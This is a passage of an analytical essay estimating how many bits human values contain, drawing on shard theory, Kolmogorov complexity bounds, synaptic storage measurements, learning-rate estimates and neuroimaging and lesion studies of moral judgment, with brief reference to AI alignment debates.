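Turner and others later developed shard theory, according to which a person's values are many separate learned influences on her decisions, called shards. When a toddler tastes something sweet, innate circuits produce a reward, and her brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before. After enough repetitions, seeing a biscuit tin activates a shard that pushes her towards it. Being comforted by her father might build another shard, which is active when he is near or when she thinks about him. As she learns more about the world, her shards come to refer to the concepts she has learned, and she may want her father to be happy even when she isn't there to see it.

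In shard theory, rewards cause a person's values but are not themselves what the person values. For example, someone who cares about her father would probably refuse a drug that made her feel as if he were happy while he suffered. The theory would also explain why people are inconsistent, since different situations activate different shards and nothing forces the shards to be consistent with each other. A complete description of a person might need to list every shard and the situations that activate it, but it might be much shorter if the shards had a common pattern.

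Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, puts more weight on language. He thinks human values are mainly concepts that the cortex learns from what other people say, although he warns that his account is speculative and probably wrong in many details. A child's cortex learns to predict words much as a language model does, and in the process learns which acts people call good, fair or shameful. Praise and punishment connect some of these concepts to the brain's reward system. The cortex also sends signals to the areas that produce dopamine, so a concept such as honesty can itself become rewarding.

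Innate rewards are strong when someone is hungry or in danger, but in Millidge's view they leave comfortable people a lot of freedom. These people often decide what to do by asking what they should do, and the answer comes largely from their culture. Approval also spreads between concepts that often appear together. Millidge uses this to explain why people's views on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate. If a party constantly mentions two policies together, supporters of one come to like the other.

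Millidge expects no coherent moral system behind all this, but he still thinks values are highly compressible. He gives no figure, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Picking one concept out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and recording how good or bad a person considers it could take another 8. At 25 bits each, 10,000 rated concepts would take 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes. Specifying how the person weighs these concepts against each other when they conflict could take many more bits.

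This figure depends on a world model that already contains the concepts, many of which are moral in Millidge's account. A commenter objected that the world model isn't neutral, because a person's goals direct what she learns about. Millidge agreed that goals affect which data the brain receives, but thought the learning itself was mostly prediction.

The same commenter doubted that innate drives have less influence when people are well fed, since the desire for status, for example, stays active. Millidge accepted this, but replied that people pursue status through whatever their society admires, so one drive can lead to very different values. The commenter also suspected that values expressed in language are partly ideas that spread well, and may not be what people care about most. This seems reasonable, since someone who sincerely says she doesn't care about worldly success may still be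 miserable when a colleague is promoted instead of her.

### How a short reward trains long values

These accounts differ about how people acquire values, but a single inequality covers all of them. Let G be the generators, meaning everything in the genome that affects what a person comes to value. Let E be a complete record of what happens to her from conception onwards, including the chance events in the womb. A program could in principle grow a brain from G, run it through E, and then ask the resulting person for her verdict on any situation. So

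K(V | E) ≤ K(G) + c,

where c is the length of the instructions for doing this, including the relevant chemistry. If G fits into 64 megabytes, her values need at most 64 megabytes plus c, provided that the receiver already has the record of her life. A receiver without it needs that information as well, which gives

K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + c′,

where c′ is a slightly larger constant. The genome alone therefore sets no useful limit on K(V), because K(E) could be enormous.

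*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argued that values stay simple because the genome can pass on only limited information about them. In the 2026 discussion of the post, a commenter pointed out that people can learn complex values from a simple innate reward. Suppose the only innate reward is that approval feels good and disapproval feels bad, and the elders of a village have views on a thousand customs, from how to greet a widow to which fish one may eat in spring. If those views follow no pattern, a child who adopts all of them acquires a thousand bits of values. A child with the same innate reward but different elders would acquire a different thousand bits.

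A long reward function doesn't guarantee complex values either. For example, its rules about heights may have little influence on someone who never leaves a flat island. The commenter also doubted that the small genome was the reason values are simpler, because any effective learning algorithm has to favour simple solutions. If the elders' views had all followed from one principle, the child might have learned that principle instead of memorising most of the views.

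In the village example, K(V | W) also depends on what we include in the world model W. If W records what the elders approve of, then "whatever the elders approve of" describes the child's values in a few words, and K(V | W) is tiny. If W leaves out other people's moral opinions, K(V | W) is about a thousand bits. The child's brain has to store those thousand bits in both cases, whether we call them values or knowledge of the elders' opinions, so a small K(V | W) doesn't show that values take up little of the brain.

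An adult couldn't store her genome and memories in place of her values, because she would have to live through her childhood again before she could judge anything. Similarly, the rules of a game can't replace AlphaZero's trained network.

### Culture and the body

Wentworth thought simple generators might make values easier to give to a machine. If researchers could identify the generators, they could supply an AI with data like what people grow up with, and it should arrive at human values, with about as much variation as there is among people from similar backgrounds. A critic questioned why only genes should count as generators. People in the Stone Age had nearly the same genes as people today but presumably quite different values, so any list of what generates modern values would have to include a great deal of history.

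Where we draw that line doesn't affect the inequality. Culture reaches a person through what she sees and hears, so it is part of E, and moving it into G only shifts bits from one term to the other. But the line matters a lot for Wentworth's proposal, because the generators are useful only together with the right experience. An AI with a human child's innate rewards that learned from the wrong data might end up with values no human has ever held.

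*EA's brain over body bias and the embodied value problem* raises a different objection, that the body has values of its own. The body keeps temperature, blood chemistry and many other quantities within healthy limits, and one could regard these limits as its preferences because it acts to maintain them. An AI that looked after people would need to know these limits. But most people have no opinion about their blood chemistry, and those who want it to stay within limits usually do because they want to stay alive and well. If values are what a person treats as good, the limits themselves mostly belong to the world model. Pain and hunger are exceptions, because people mind them directly.

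Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, has tried to estimate the size of human values as a whole rather than of their generators. He accepts that, with unlimited computation, the genome sets an upper limit on the part that doesn't depend on history and society. But he is more interested in how much an AI of roughly human ability would need to be told explicitly, which he estimates from books. Twenty volumes of a thousand pages each on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, or about 100 megabytes, might teach it to keep one species of animal alive. He guesses that parents learn a similar amount about raising children. His generous upper figure is a hundred large books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology, which would take up 100 gigabytes, or perhaps a terabyte with pictures. This gives a range of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, and he notes that even the upper end would fit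 on a USB stick.

Those books mostly contain knowledge of the world. A veterinary manual explains which drugs harm a horse, and anyone who already wants the horse to live can use it without new values. But the lower figure leaves out the information inside the language model that Dearnaley lets the AI consult to predict how people would react. One reader pointed out that an AI that already had a snapshot of the internet would need a much shorter additional description of human values, and that this shorter length was the more relevant one.

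## Whether values are too small to fill the brain's spare capacity

Dearnaley estimated how much people would have to tell a machine about human values. The top of his range was a terabyte, which is more than anyone could learn. The LessWrong comment of early 2026 is about the smaller set of values that one person's brain holds. In a footnote, the commenter wrote that human values are not "particularly simple at all" but are also "not so big they eat up all spare capacity in the human brain".

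The footnote is in the same reply to *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* that attributed any tendency towards simplicity to how brains learn rather than to the small genome.

A brain with plenty of free storage doesn't need to look for simple rules to save space. The commenter probably meant that it finds them anyway, so values end up much shorter than a full record of the experience behind them. The claim also assumes realistic limits on computation, since the commenter accepted that a few bits might be enough without those limits.

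### An argument for the claim

The commenter gave no argument for the footnote, but we can reconstruct one:

- A human brain can store a great deal of information.
- Values share that storage with everything else a person knows.
- Adults who already have values can still learn more, so some of their storage must be free.
- Values therefore fall well short of filling the storage that everything else leaves over.

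Researchers have measured part of what we need to know about the brain's storage, mainly in rats. We can safely assume that values share this storage with other knowledge, because a belief that promises matter is useless to someone who doesn't know what promises are. Adults keep learning, but they may not need free storage to do so, because they might be overwriting something else.

Free storage in the brain would show only that values haven't used all of it, which is the literal claim. To show that values need far less storage than is available, we would need to know how much they take up, and nobody has measured that.

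### How many bits a synapse can store

Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A synapse with two distinguishable strengths could store one bit, and one with 26 could store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, got this figure from a natural experiment in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon, and occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have the same history of signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. The researchers reconstructed the tissue from electron microscope images and measured the spine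 heads, the small bulbs on which such synapses sit, because larger heads go with stronger synapses.

In 17 such pairs from three rats, the two heads were nearly the same size. The typical spread within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the mean, while the largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. For an ideal observer to tell two sizes apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception, they have to differ by about 17 per cent. The number of such steps from the smallest head to the largest is

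log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26.

Bartol and colleagues treat 4.7 bits as a lower bound, partly because measurement errors could make the pairs look less alike than they are.

Later work from the same group gives slightly lower figures than it reported in 2015. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted 288 spine heads into 24 sizes that don't overlap, with a standard error of more than five sizes. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would store 4.59 bits. Because some are rarer than others, the figure for the sample was 4.1 bits. That is only about four times as much as a simple on/off switch would hold, although the Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) presents the result as evidence that the brain can store ten times more than scientists had thought.

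The number of bits also differs between parts of the brain. Samavat et al. (2022) had already reported in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* that spine heads in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, had only five distinguishable sizes, or 2 bits. Half an hour after the researchers induced lasting strengthening in the synapses, the heads had ten sizes, or 3 bits.

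Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply about 10¹⁴ human synapses by 5 bits each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes, which they round to 50. The number of synapses is uncertain too. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, so at 2 to 5 bits per synapse the total could be from 2 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That range covers only the strengths of synapses. The brain can also grow new synapses, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the choice of where they grow as stored information. If a new synapse could go to any of 1,000 places, choosing one would store another 10 bits. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimate of the storage needed for a computer copy of a brain also includes such choices. According to the online essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*,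 their estimate allows eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections, with four of the eight bytes recording what connects to what, for a total of 8,000 terabytes.

However, much of this storage may be unusable. An ideal observer could inspect every synapse, but a brain has to retrieve its memories through the activity of its own neurons. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* also finds, in a mathematical model of memory, that synapses interact in storing information, so we can't learn how much a network remembers by examining them one at a time. Zheng and Meister themselves call 50 terabytes a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a working brain.

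### What people take in and what they keep

Zheng and Meister tighten the estimate by asking how fast people can take in information. A skilled typist copies about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist takes in about 10 bits a second. In 2018 a champion memoriser learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the memoriser took in about 18 bits a second. The other tasks that Zheng and Meister reviewed gave rates of roughly 5 to 50 bits a second.

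Someone who learned 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add at most 6 × 10⁹ bits for the genome and conclude that the brain has about ten thousand times more storage than it needs. Even at 50 bits a second, a century of learning would come to only 20 gigabytes.

Their conclusion depends on what the rate includes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. If the typist presses a key slightly harder, she produces the same letter, so the extra force doesn't count. A typing test also wouldn't register any memory she has of a colleague's voice from that afternoon.

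Meanwhile, her senses deliver about a billion bits a second, and she might learn from them without trying. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who points out that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses but live for only about 10⁹ seconds. Experience would have to supply about 100,000 constraints a second to set all those synapses, and he thinks only perception can supply that many.

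Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed some of the wiring in their visual cortex. The kittens had learned at most that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Such general facts hold everywhere in a scene, so the brain needn't learn them separately for each point. This reply works well for the angles of lines but less well for faces and voices, which people have to learn one at a time. However, Hinton's calculation assumes that experience sets every synapse, which Zheng and Meister deny.

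Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that people retain about a billion bits. He used several methods, and *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces the results. Tests of reading suggested that people store 1.2 bits a second, and tests of picture recognition suggested 2.3. Over 70 years, those rates add up to 1.8 and 3.4 billion bits. An estimate from people's knowledge of words came to half a billion bits.

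He also allowed for forgetting. If a person stores r bits a second and loses a fraction λ of her memories each second, her total store M changes at the rate

dM/dt = r − λM

and stops growing when M = r/λ. With Landauer's central figures of 2 bits a second for r and one billionth for λ, the limit is 2 billion bits.

Forgetting weakens the argument that adults must have room left because they can still learn. In this model, someone whose memory is full still learns 2 bits every second and forgets 2 others, so her learning doesn't show that she has free storage. One theory is that adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three or four because later learning overwrote those memories.

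These estimates differ by a factor of a million or more because they measure different things. The synapse count gives the number of states a brain could be in, while the intake rate limits how many bits of that state a person's experiences could determine. Landauer counted only what people remember well enough to use in a test. His figure probably underestimates how much a person has learned in total, since tests of reading and pictures hardly measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

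### Whether the unused storage is really spare

If people learn about 10¹⁰ bits and have synapses that can store more than 10¹⁴, most of the storage looks empty. Landauer speculated that this extra capacity lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively.

Similarly, engineers can often make a trained artificial neural network much smaller without losing much of its ability, but they find it hard to train the small version from scratch. One explanation is that extra connections give a learner more ways to reach a good solution. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* suggests that brains may be oversized for the same reason. But the extra storage probably doesn't consist of copies. Zheng and Meister found little evidence that the brain duplicates neurons, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can destroy sight in part of the visual field.

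A short description also doesn't guarantee that something takes up little of the brain. The essay estimates that a program that plays Go better than any human takes up about 300 megabytes. If a human champion's brain held a petabyte and stored the game as efficiently, Go would use less than 0.00003 per cent of it. The essay argues that this is hard to believe, partly because London taxi drivers who memorise the city's streets show visible changes in the hippocampus.

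The essay nevertheless concludes that people's religious and political views use only a small fraction of the brain. Whales, dolphins and some non-human primates have fairly similar numbers of neurons to humans, which suggests that mammals need most of their neurons for tasks such as seeing and moving. This makes the conclusion more likely but doesn't prove it, because a person might use the same neurons to recognise someone's face and to remember being cheated by them.

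### Ten times as much as a language

To compare values with these capacities, we need to estimate how much information values contain. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) shows how one might make such an estimate. It divides what an average English-speaking adult has learned about the language into parts and gives each part a lower bound, a best guess and an upper bound. The best guesses include 750 bits for speech sounds, 400,000 for the forms of words and 12 million for their meanings, and the total is 12.5 million bits. Grammar accounts for very little of the total, even in the upper bounds.

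The estimate is rough, since the bounds for word meanings alone run from about half a million to 40 million bits. But it shows that the size of a language's grammar is a poor guide to the size of the whole language. If morality is similar, a list of principles such as Ross's seven duties would take few bits, and most of the information would be about what counts as a harm, a promise or an insult. Anyone who applied the method to values would have to avoid counting the same information as part of both language and values, because an adult who understands the word "cruel" has already learned much of what she needs to recognise cruelty.

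Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a person's values took ten times as much storage as her language, or 125 million bits (about 16 megabytes). Their share would depend on which estimate of capacity we used:

| What we compare values with | Size in bits | Share that values would take | Number of languages that would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.000025% | 40 million |
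| A century of learning at 10 bits a second | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.4% | 2,400 |
| What an adult remembers, on the 1986 estimate | 10⁹ | 12.5% | 80 |

If the brain uses its extra storage for redundancy, the synapse count is a poor guide to how much of the brain values take up. Suppose the brain spreads everything a person has learned over all her synapses, with about the same redundancy throughout. Then no synapse is idle, and values take up the same share of her synapses as of what she has learned. In this example, that share is about 0.4 per cent if we count a century of learning. This is still a small part of the brain, but it is more than ten thousand times larger than the synapse count suggests.

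The commenter's claim is therefore plausible. Even on Landauer's estimate, values would have to be 80 times as large as a language to leave no room for anything else. If values filled the spare capacity, we might expect people who adopt an elaborate religious code in middle age to forget a noticeable amount of what they knew before. In everyday life, they don't seem to.

But the claim is also very weak. A description of 10¹² bits would use only 0.2 per cent of the storage implied by the synapse count, yet it would fill about 40 million printed pages. Someone who thinks nobody could ever write human values down can therefore accept the claim, and so can a hedonist, who has a single principle. Another commenter in the thread took eight gigabytes, the size of a language model, as a limit for a decent approximation of goodness. That would be only about 0.01 per cent of the same storage.

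### What children's learning shows

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a stronger claim in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, arguing that values must be simple because children learn them. This argument was part of a wider case for optimism about AI. They put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at 1 per cent, according to Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

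Their argument has some force. No one has to learn all of chemistry, because chemists can divide the subject among themselves. But nearly everyone has to learn right from wrong, and most children know a good deal about it before they leave primary school. No child could learn values that took 10¹² bits, and no adult could either if Zheng and Meister are right about how fast people learn.

However, children can learn a great deal. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate implies that they learn nearly 2,000 bits of language a day for 18 years, which would take little more than three minutes a day at 10 bits a second. At that rate, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day could take in about 790 million bits in five years. If only one per cent of that was about right and wrong, she could learn nearly 8 million bits of values, almost two-thirds as much information as a language. So the limit set by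 childhood learning is much lower than the one set by the size of the brain, but it still allows values that would fill hundreds of pages.

Innate reward signals may also make some values easy for children to learn, and a child knows a lot about the world before her parents explain a rule to her. "Don't take Tom's toy" is a short lesson for a child who understands that toys have owners and that Tom will be upset. If G is her innate machinery and W is what she already knows about the world, she needs about K(V | G, W) bits from the lessons, which may be far fewer than K(V).

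Byrnes agreed that innate human drives are probably simple compared with a large trained AI model, but he didn't see why that mattered when nobody knows what they are. Kaj Sotala replied that simple drives might be easier to find by experiment, and therefore easier to reproduce in an AI. That would be an advantage, but it depends on how simple the drives are, however complex the values they produce.

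Another difficulty is that a child can know what adults consider wrong without caring about it herself. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* similarly objects that the essay's point about learning values is a conflation, since nobody had disputed that an AI could work out what people want. A six-year-old who can list everything her teacher forbids, and would happily do all of it when nobody was looking, has learned facts about her teacher but not yet the values behind the rules.

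Most people also keep learning about right and wrong long after childhood. A six-year-old may know that she should keep promises, but she probably has no view on whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect someone else, or on how much grown children owe their parents. Adults sometimes answer such questions by applying old values to new facts, which adds nothing to K(V | W). But they can also come to value new things. For example, someone who never cared how animals were treated may start to care at forty and give up meat. If one per cent of what people took in over 70 years of 16-hour days was about right and wrong, they could learn roughly 150 million bits of values, or 12 times as much as a language.

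## Where in the brain values are processed

When someone starts to care about animals at forty, her brain must have changed physically, but nobody can find that change and measure how many bits of information it contains. Neuroscientists can see which regions become more active when she chooses between two dinners or judges a cruel farmer, and they can test how people judge after an injury has destroyed part of the brain. These results are often taken as a guide to how much of the brain values occupy.

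Most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide. Each cube contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and its oxygen level rises when they are more active.

### A common currency

A person could choose between an apple and a cinema ticket by rating both on one scale and picking the one with the higher rating. Neuroscientists call an option's position on this scale its subjective value. The term covers any preference, so water has a high subjective value for a thirsty person even if she would not list it among her values.

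In *The valuation system* (2013), Bartra, McGuire and Kable combined 206 imaging studies with a total of 3,857 healthy young adults, typically about 17 per study. The participants won or lost money, tasted drinks, looked at pictures or received social feedback. The researchers marked where each study found activity rising or falling with subjective value, drew a 10-millimetre-radius sphere around each place, and counted how many studies' spheres covered each point in the brain. Of the 200 studies that found places where activity rose with value, 42 per cent reported one near a single point in the left striatum, deep in the brain, and 23.5 per cent reported one near a single point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

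Some regions responded strongly to both large gains and large losses, so they probably register how much an outcome matters rather than how good it is. Activity in the vmPFC and the lower front part of the striatum mostly rose with value. This held for money and for basic rewards such as drinks, both when people were choosing and when they received the result. Bartra and colleagues concluded that these two regions form a general valuation system.

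Later work mostly agrees. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) combined 24 studies in which 731 people bid for goods in an auction designed to reveal the most they would pay. Activity in the lower striatum on both sides, and in parts of the frontal lobe outside the vmPFC, rose with the bids. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, an experiment with 18 people, found that activity in the vmPFC tracked only value, while the lower striatum also responded to how much the outcome mattered.

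Reports of rising activity clustered more densely than reports of falling activity in about 34 cubic centimetres of tissue, or about 3 per cent of a 1,200-cubic-centimetre brain. If we include every area where reports of rising activity clustered more than chance would predict, the figure is about 9 per cent. Both figures depend on the method, which treats each report as a sphere of 4 cubic centimetres.

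These studies tested how people value drinks and small sums of money, not whether they would put a price on their baby's safety or eat pork. A common scale for drinks and small sums is therefore compatible with Geoffrey Miller's view that taboos work differently.

### Traces of reward almost everywhere

If half the voxels in a region (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) become more active after a win and half become less active, the region's average activity stays the same. A classifier, a program trained to tell two conditions apart, can still use the pattern. In 2011, Timothy Vickery and colleagues scanned people playing simple games, such as rock-paper-scissors, against a computer. Their classifier could tell wins from losses using activity from nearly any part of the brain.

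In mice, researchers can record single neurons with electrodes. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports widespread responses to rewards. The recordings covered 279 brain areas in 139 mice from 12 laboratories, according to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, and all the mice did the same visual task.

Some of these signals may have little to do with reward, since a mouse that receives a drop of water also moves to lick it up. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) reports movement-related signals across much of the brain, based on more than 50,000 neurons. A review, *Multiregion neuronal activity*, describes another visual task in which neurons in nearly all of 42 regions responded non-specifically.

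Even a true reward signal can be widespread without values being stored everywhere. If an animal learns partly by reinforcement, many of its neurons need to receive a signal about the reward, but they don't need to contain any information about why water is good. So the "3 per cent" and "nearly everywhere" findings are compatible. Bartra and colleagues looked for places where many studies found activity rising with value, while Vickery's team looked for any trace of the outcome.

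### Everywhere and maybe nowhere

Early imaging studies of morality looked for a region that handled only moral questions. *Where in the brain is morality?* (Young and Dungan, 2012) describes a study in which people read sentences such as "We break the law when necessary" and "Stones are made of water". The moral sentences produced more activity in the vmPFC, but unlike the other sentences, they also involved people and feelings. Other researchers compared moral and non-moral pictures matched for emotional force or for the number of people in them. The moral pictures still mainly activated regions known for processing emotion and for working out what other people think.

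Young and Dungan therefore concluded that morality is everywhere in the brain, because moral judgment uses emotion, knowledge of other minds, reasoning about causes, self-control and much else. They added that it may also be nowhere, because no one had found a region or system that served morality alone. Greene and Young (2020) later compared morality to vehicles, which may have pedals, sails or a nuclear reactor and are grouped together only because of what they are for.

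Young and Dungan also write that moral cognition "takes up substantial space in the brain". Most of this space serves other purposes too, so this is compatible with the claim that values leave capacity to spare. They point out that people can judge the volume of a can from its height and radius without having a separate faculty for volume. Similarly, a rule such as "intention plus causation plus harm equals wrong" is very short, although a person needs a large part of her brain to work out whether someone intended a harm and caused it. We therefore can't infer from widespread activity whether K(V | W) is small or large.

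We could easily mistake a change in this supporting work for a change in values. In one experiment, Young and her colleagues used magnetic stimulation to briefly disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that people use to think about what others believe and intend. The participants then judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently. They presumably still thought that attempted murder was wrong, but gave less weight to what the attacker had meant to do.

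Researchers later tested whether different moral concerns produce different brain activity. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing based on Haidt's moral foundations. Judgments about every foundation activated many of the regions that people use to think about other minds, but UC Santa Barbara reported that a classifier could identify from a scan which foundation a judgment involved. The researchers trained the classifier on all but one participant and tested it on the one left out, so its accuracy depended on patterns that people share. According to PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition*, most participants were young adults connected to a university.

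Hopp thinks monists and pluralists can both be right, because the regions are shared but the patterns within them differ. Other analyses divide moral activity differently. In *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022) scanned 27 people and found two main patterns, one related to emotional and empathic arousal and the other to breaches of the group-based foundations. Neither pattern separated the individual foundations. Chen et al. (2025) showed people a full-length film without giving them a task and organised the moral content into four dimensions: virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion.

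These results conflict less than they seem to. A classifier can use any difference between the conditions, however small, whereas Khoudary and colleagues looked for the few patterns that explained most of the activity. The difference a classifier uses may not be moral, because stories about purity tend to mention bodies and stories about authority tend to mention bosses. Lauer (2025) had 30 people judge 120 pictures from ten moral categories, and could tell every pair of categories apart better than chance using only activity in the occipital lobe, a region at the back of the brain that mainly processes what people see. This region probably responds to what cruelty looks like rather than containing the belief that cruelty is wrong.

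### What people lose with part of the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries can show whether a region is necessary for a judgment, which scans can't. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six adults who had vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain to 12 patients whose damage lay outside the main emotional regions and 12 healthy people. Everyone answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. Eighteen raised no moral issue, 11 involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar, and 21 involved direct personal harm, such as pushing someone in front of the boxcar.

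The six patients differed from the others only in the 13 hardest cases of personal harm. In one of these, a parent has to smother a baby to save a group of people. The six patients' odds of accepting the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients. If 40 per cent of healthy people accepted an action, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 76 per cent of patients like these accepted it. In the eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it, all six patients refused, as nearly everyone else did.

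Patients with this kind of damage usually still know what society considers right and wrong, and these six had generally normal intelligence. But five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder losses. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that such patients rely on rules they can state, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. When the rules conflict, they lack the horror that makes other people hesitate. The patients seem to still know Ross's duties but to have lost part of what people use to weigh one duty against another.

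So a person can know a moral rule without being moved by it in the usual way, like the six-year-old who knows what her teacher forbids. The evidence also suggests that the rules are stored at least partly outside the vmPFC, because the patients had lost much of it and still knew them.

People whose prefrontal cortex is damaged early in life may never learn moral rules properly. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered such damage as infants. Unlike patients injured as adults, they did badly on tests of moral reasoning. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, which reviews such cases, reports that early damage can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists repeated attempts to correct it, and to indifference to future consequences. The prefrontal cortex may therefore be more important for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it. This would fit Steven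 Byrnes's idea that signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem train the rest of the brain, since the vmPFC connects to brainstem regions that produce the bodily responses in emotion. But two people are too few to rule out other explanations, including differences in which tissue they lost.

Koenigs and colleagues' sample of six patients is not much larger. If one patient changed her answer, the group's result on that question would move by 17 percentage points, and the comparison with healthy people in the hardest cases only just reached the usual threshold for significance. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* notes that other teams have found the same thing, so the main finding is more secure than this suggests. But all of these studies asked about imaginary choices.

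The explanation is less certain than the finding. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Patients with vmPFC damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, although refusing costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple loss of emotion can't explain both these refusals and the coolly calculated answers to the dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens both concern for others and control over anger at personal slights. That may be true, but it is a more complicated account of the region's role than a simple loss of emotion.

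Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and imagining scenes, has the opposite effect on answers to the dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to accept harming one person to save others, and skin measurements showed that they were more emotionally aroused. This is probably because people who can't picture the whole scene react differently to what is left of it. A change in moral judgments after damage to a region therefore doesn't by itself show that the region stores values.

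### Activity is not storage

For several reasons, these results can't be turned into a number of bits by multiplying the brain's storage capacity by the share of its volume involved. That calculation would take Bartra and colleagues' 34 cubic centimetres, which are about 3 per cent of the brain, and assign them 3 per cent of the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits that the brain's synapses might hold, or 1.5 × 10¹³ bits.

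If the vmPFC's activity represents how good an option is, the vmPFC may need to hold only a few bits at any moment, and the knowledge that makes the option good or bad may be elsewhere. Similarly, a supermarket till is busy all day and every sale depends on it, but the prices it adds up may be stored on a computer in another building. Cutting the till's cable would stop every sale without erasing any prices. A small brain injury could likewise disconnect a person's judgments from a large store of values that is still intact.

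Some brain areas that process values also have other functions. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 experiments and found that parts of the vmPFC and the posterior cingulate cortex belong to two networks. Activity in one tracks subjective value, while the other, the default mode network, becomes less active when people concentrate on a task. Because these areas are also active when people aren't choosing anything, we can't count all of their storage as storage for values.

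Scans are just as likely to miss parts of the brain that values depend on. A woman's conviction that the body is sacred might depend on synapses spread across her cortex, few of which change their activity enough for a scanner to detect, so the 3 per cent would not include them.

### Counting bits in a scan

Decoding comes closer to a measurement in bits, because it tests how well a judgment can be predicted from brain activity. The preprint *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues) trained a program on scans of 64 people to predict how wrong they would rate an act, then tested it on three other groups of about 30 people each. Even with the occipital lobe excluded, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.71 in the first group, always tested on data left out of the training, and at 0.54, 0.51 and 0.39 in the others.

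If the predictions and the ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r corresponds to

−½ log₂(1 − r²)

bits per rating. This comes to about half a bit for the first group and an eighth of a bit for the last. Within one person, where it doesn't matter that some people give harsher ratings than others, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.91, or roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits. A rating on a five-point scale can carry at most 2.3 bits.

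These bits can't simply be added up, because a single short rule might have produced all the ratings. Many of the bits may also be about the story, for instance how badly the victim was hurt. To isolate the part that concerns values, researchers would have to measure what activity adds once they know what the person believes about the facts:

I(M; A | F) = H(M | F) − H(M | F, A)

Here M is the judgment, A is the brain activity and F is everything the person believes about the case. H is the average number of bits still needed to record the judgment. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who knows F still needs 0.9 bits per judgment, and that a brain scan reduces this to 0.6. The scan then supplies 0.3 bits that the person's factual beliefs do not.

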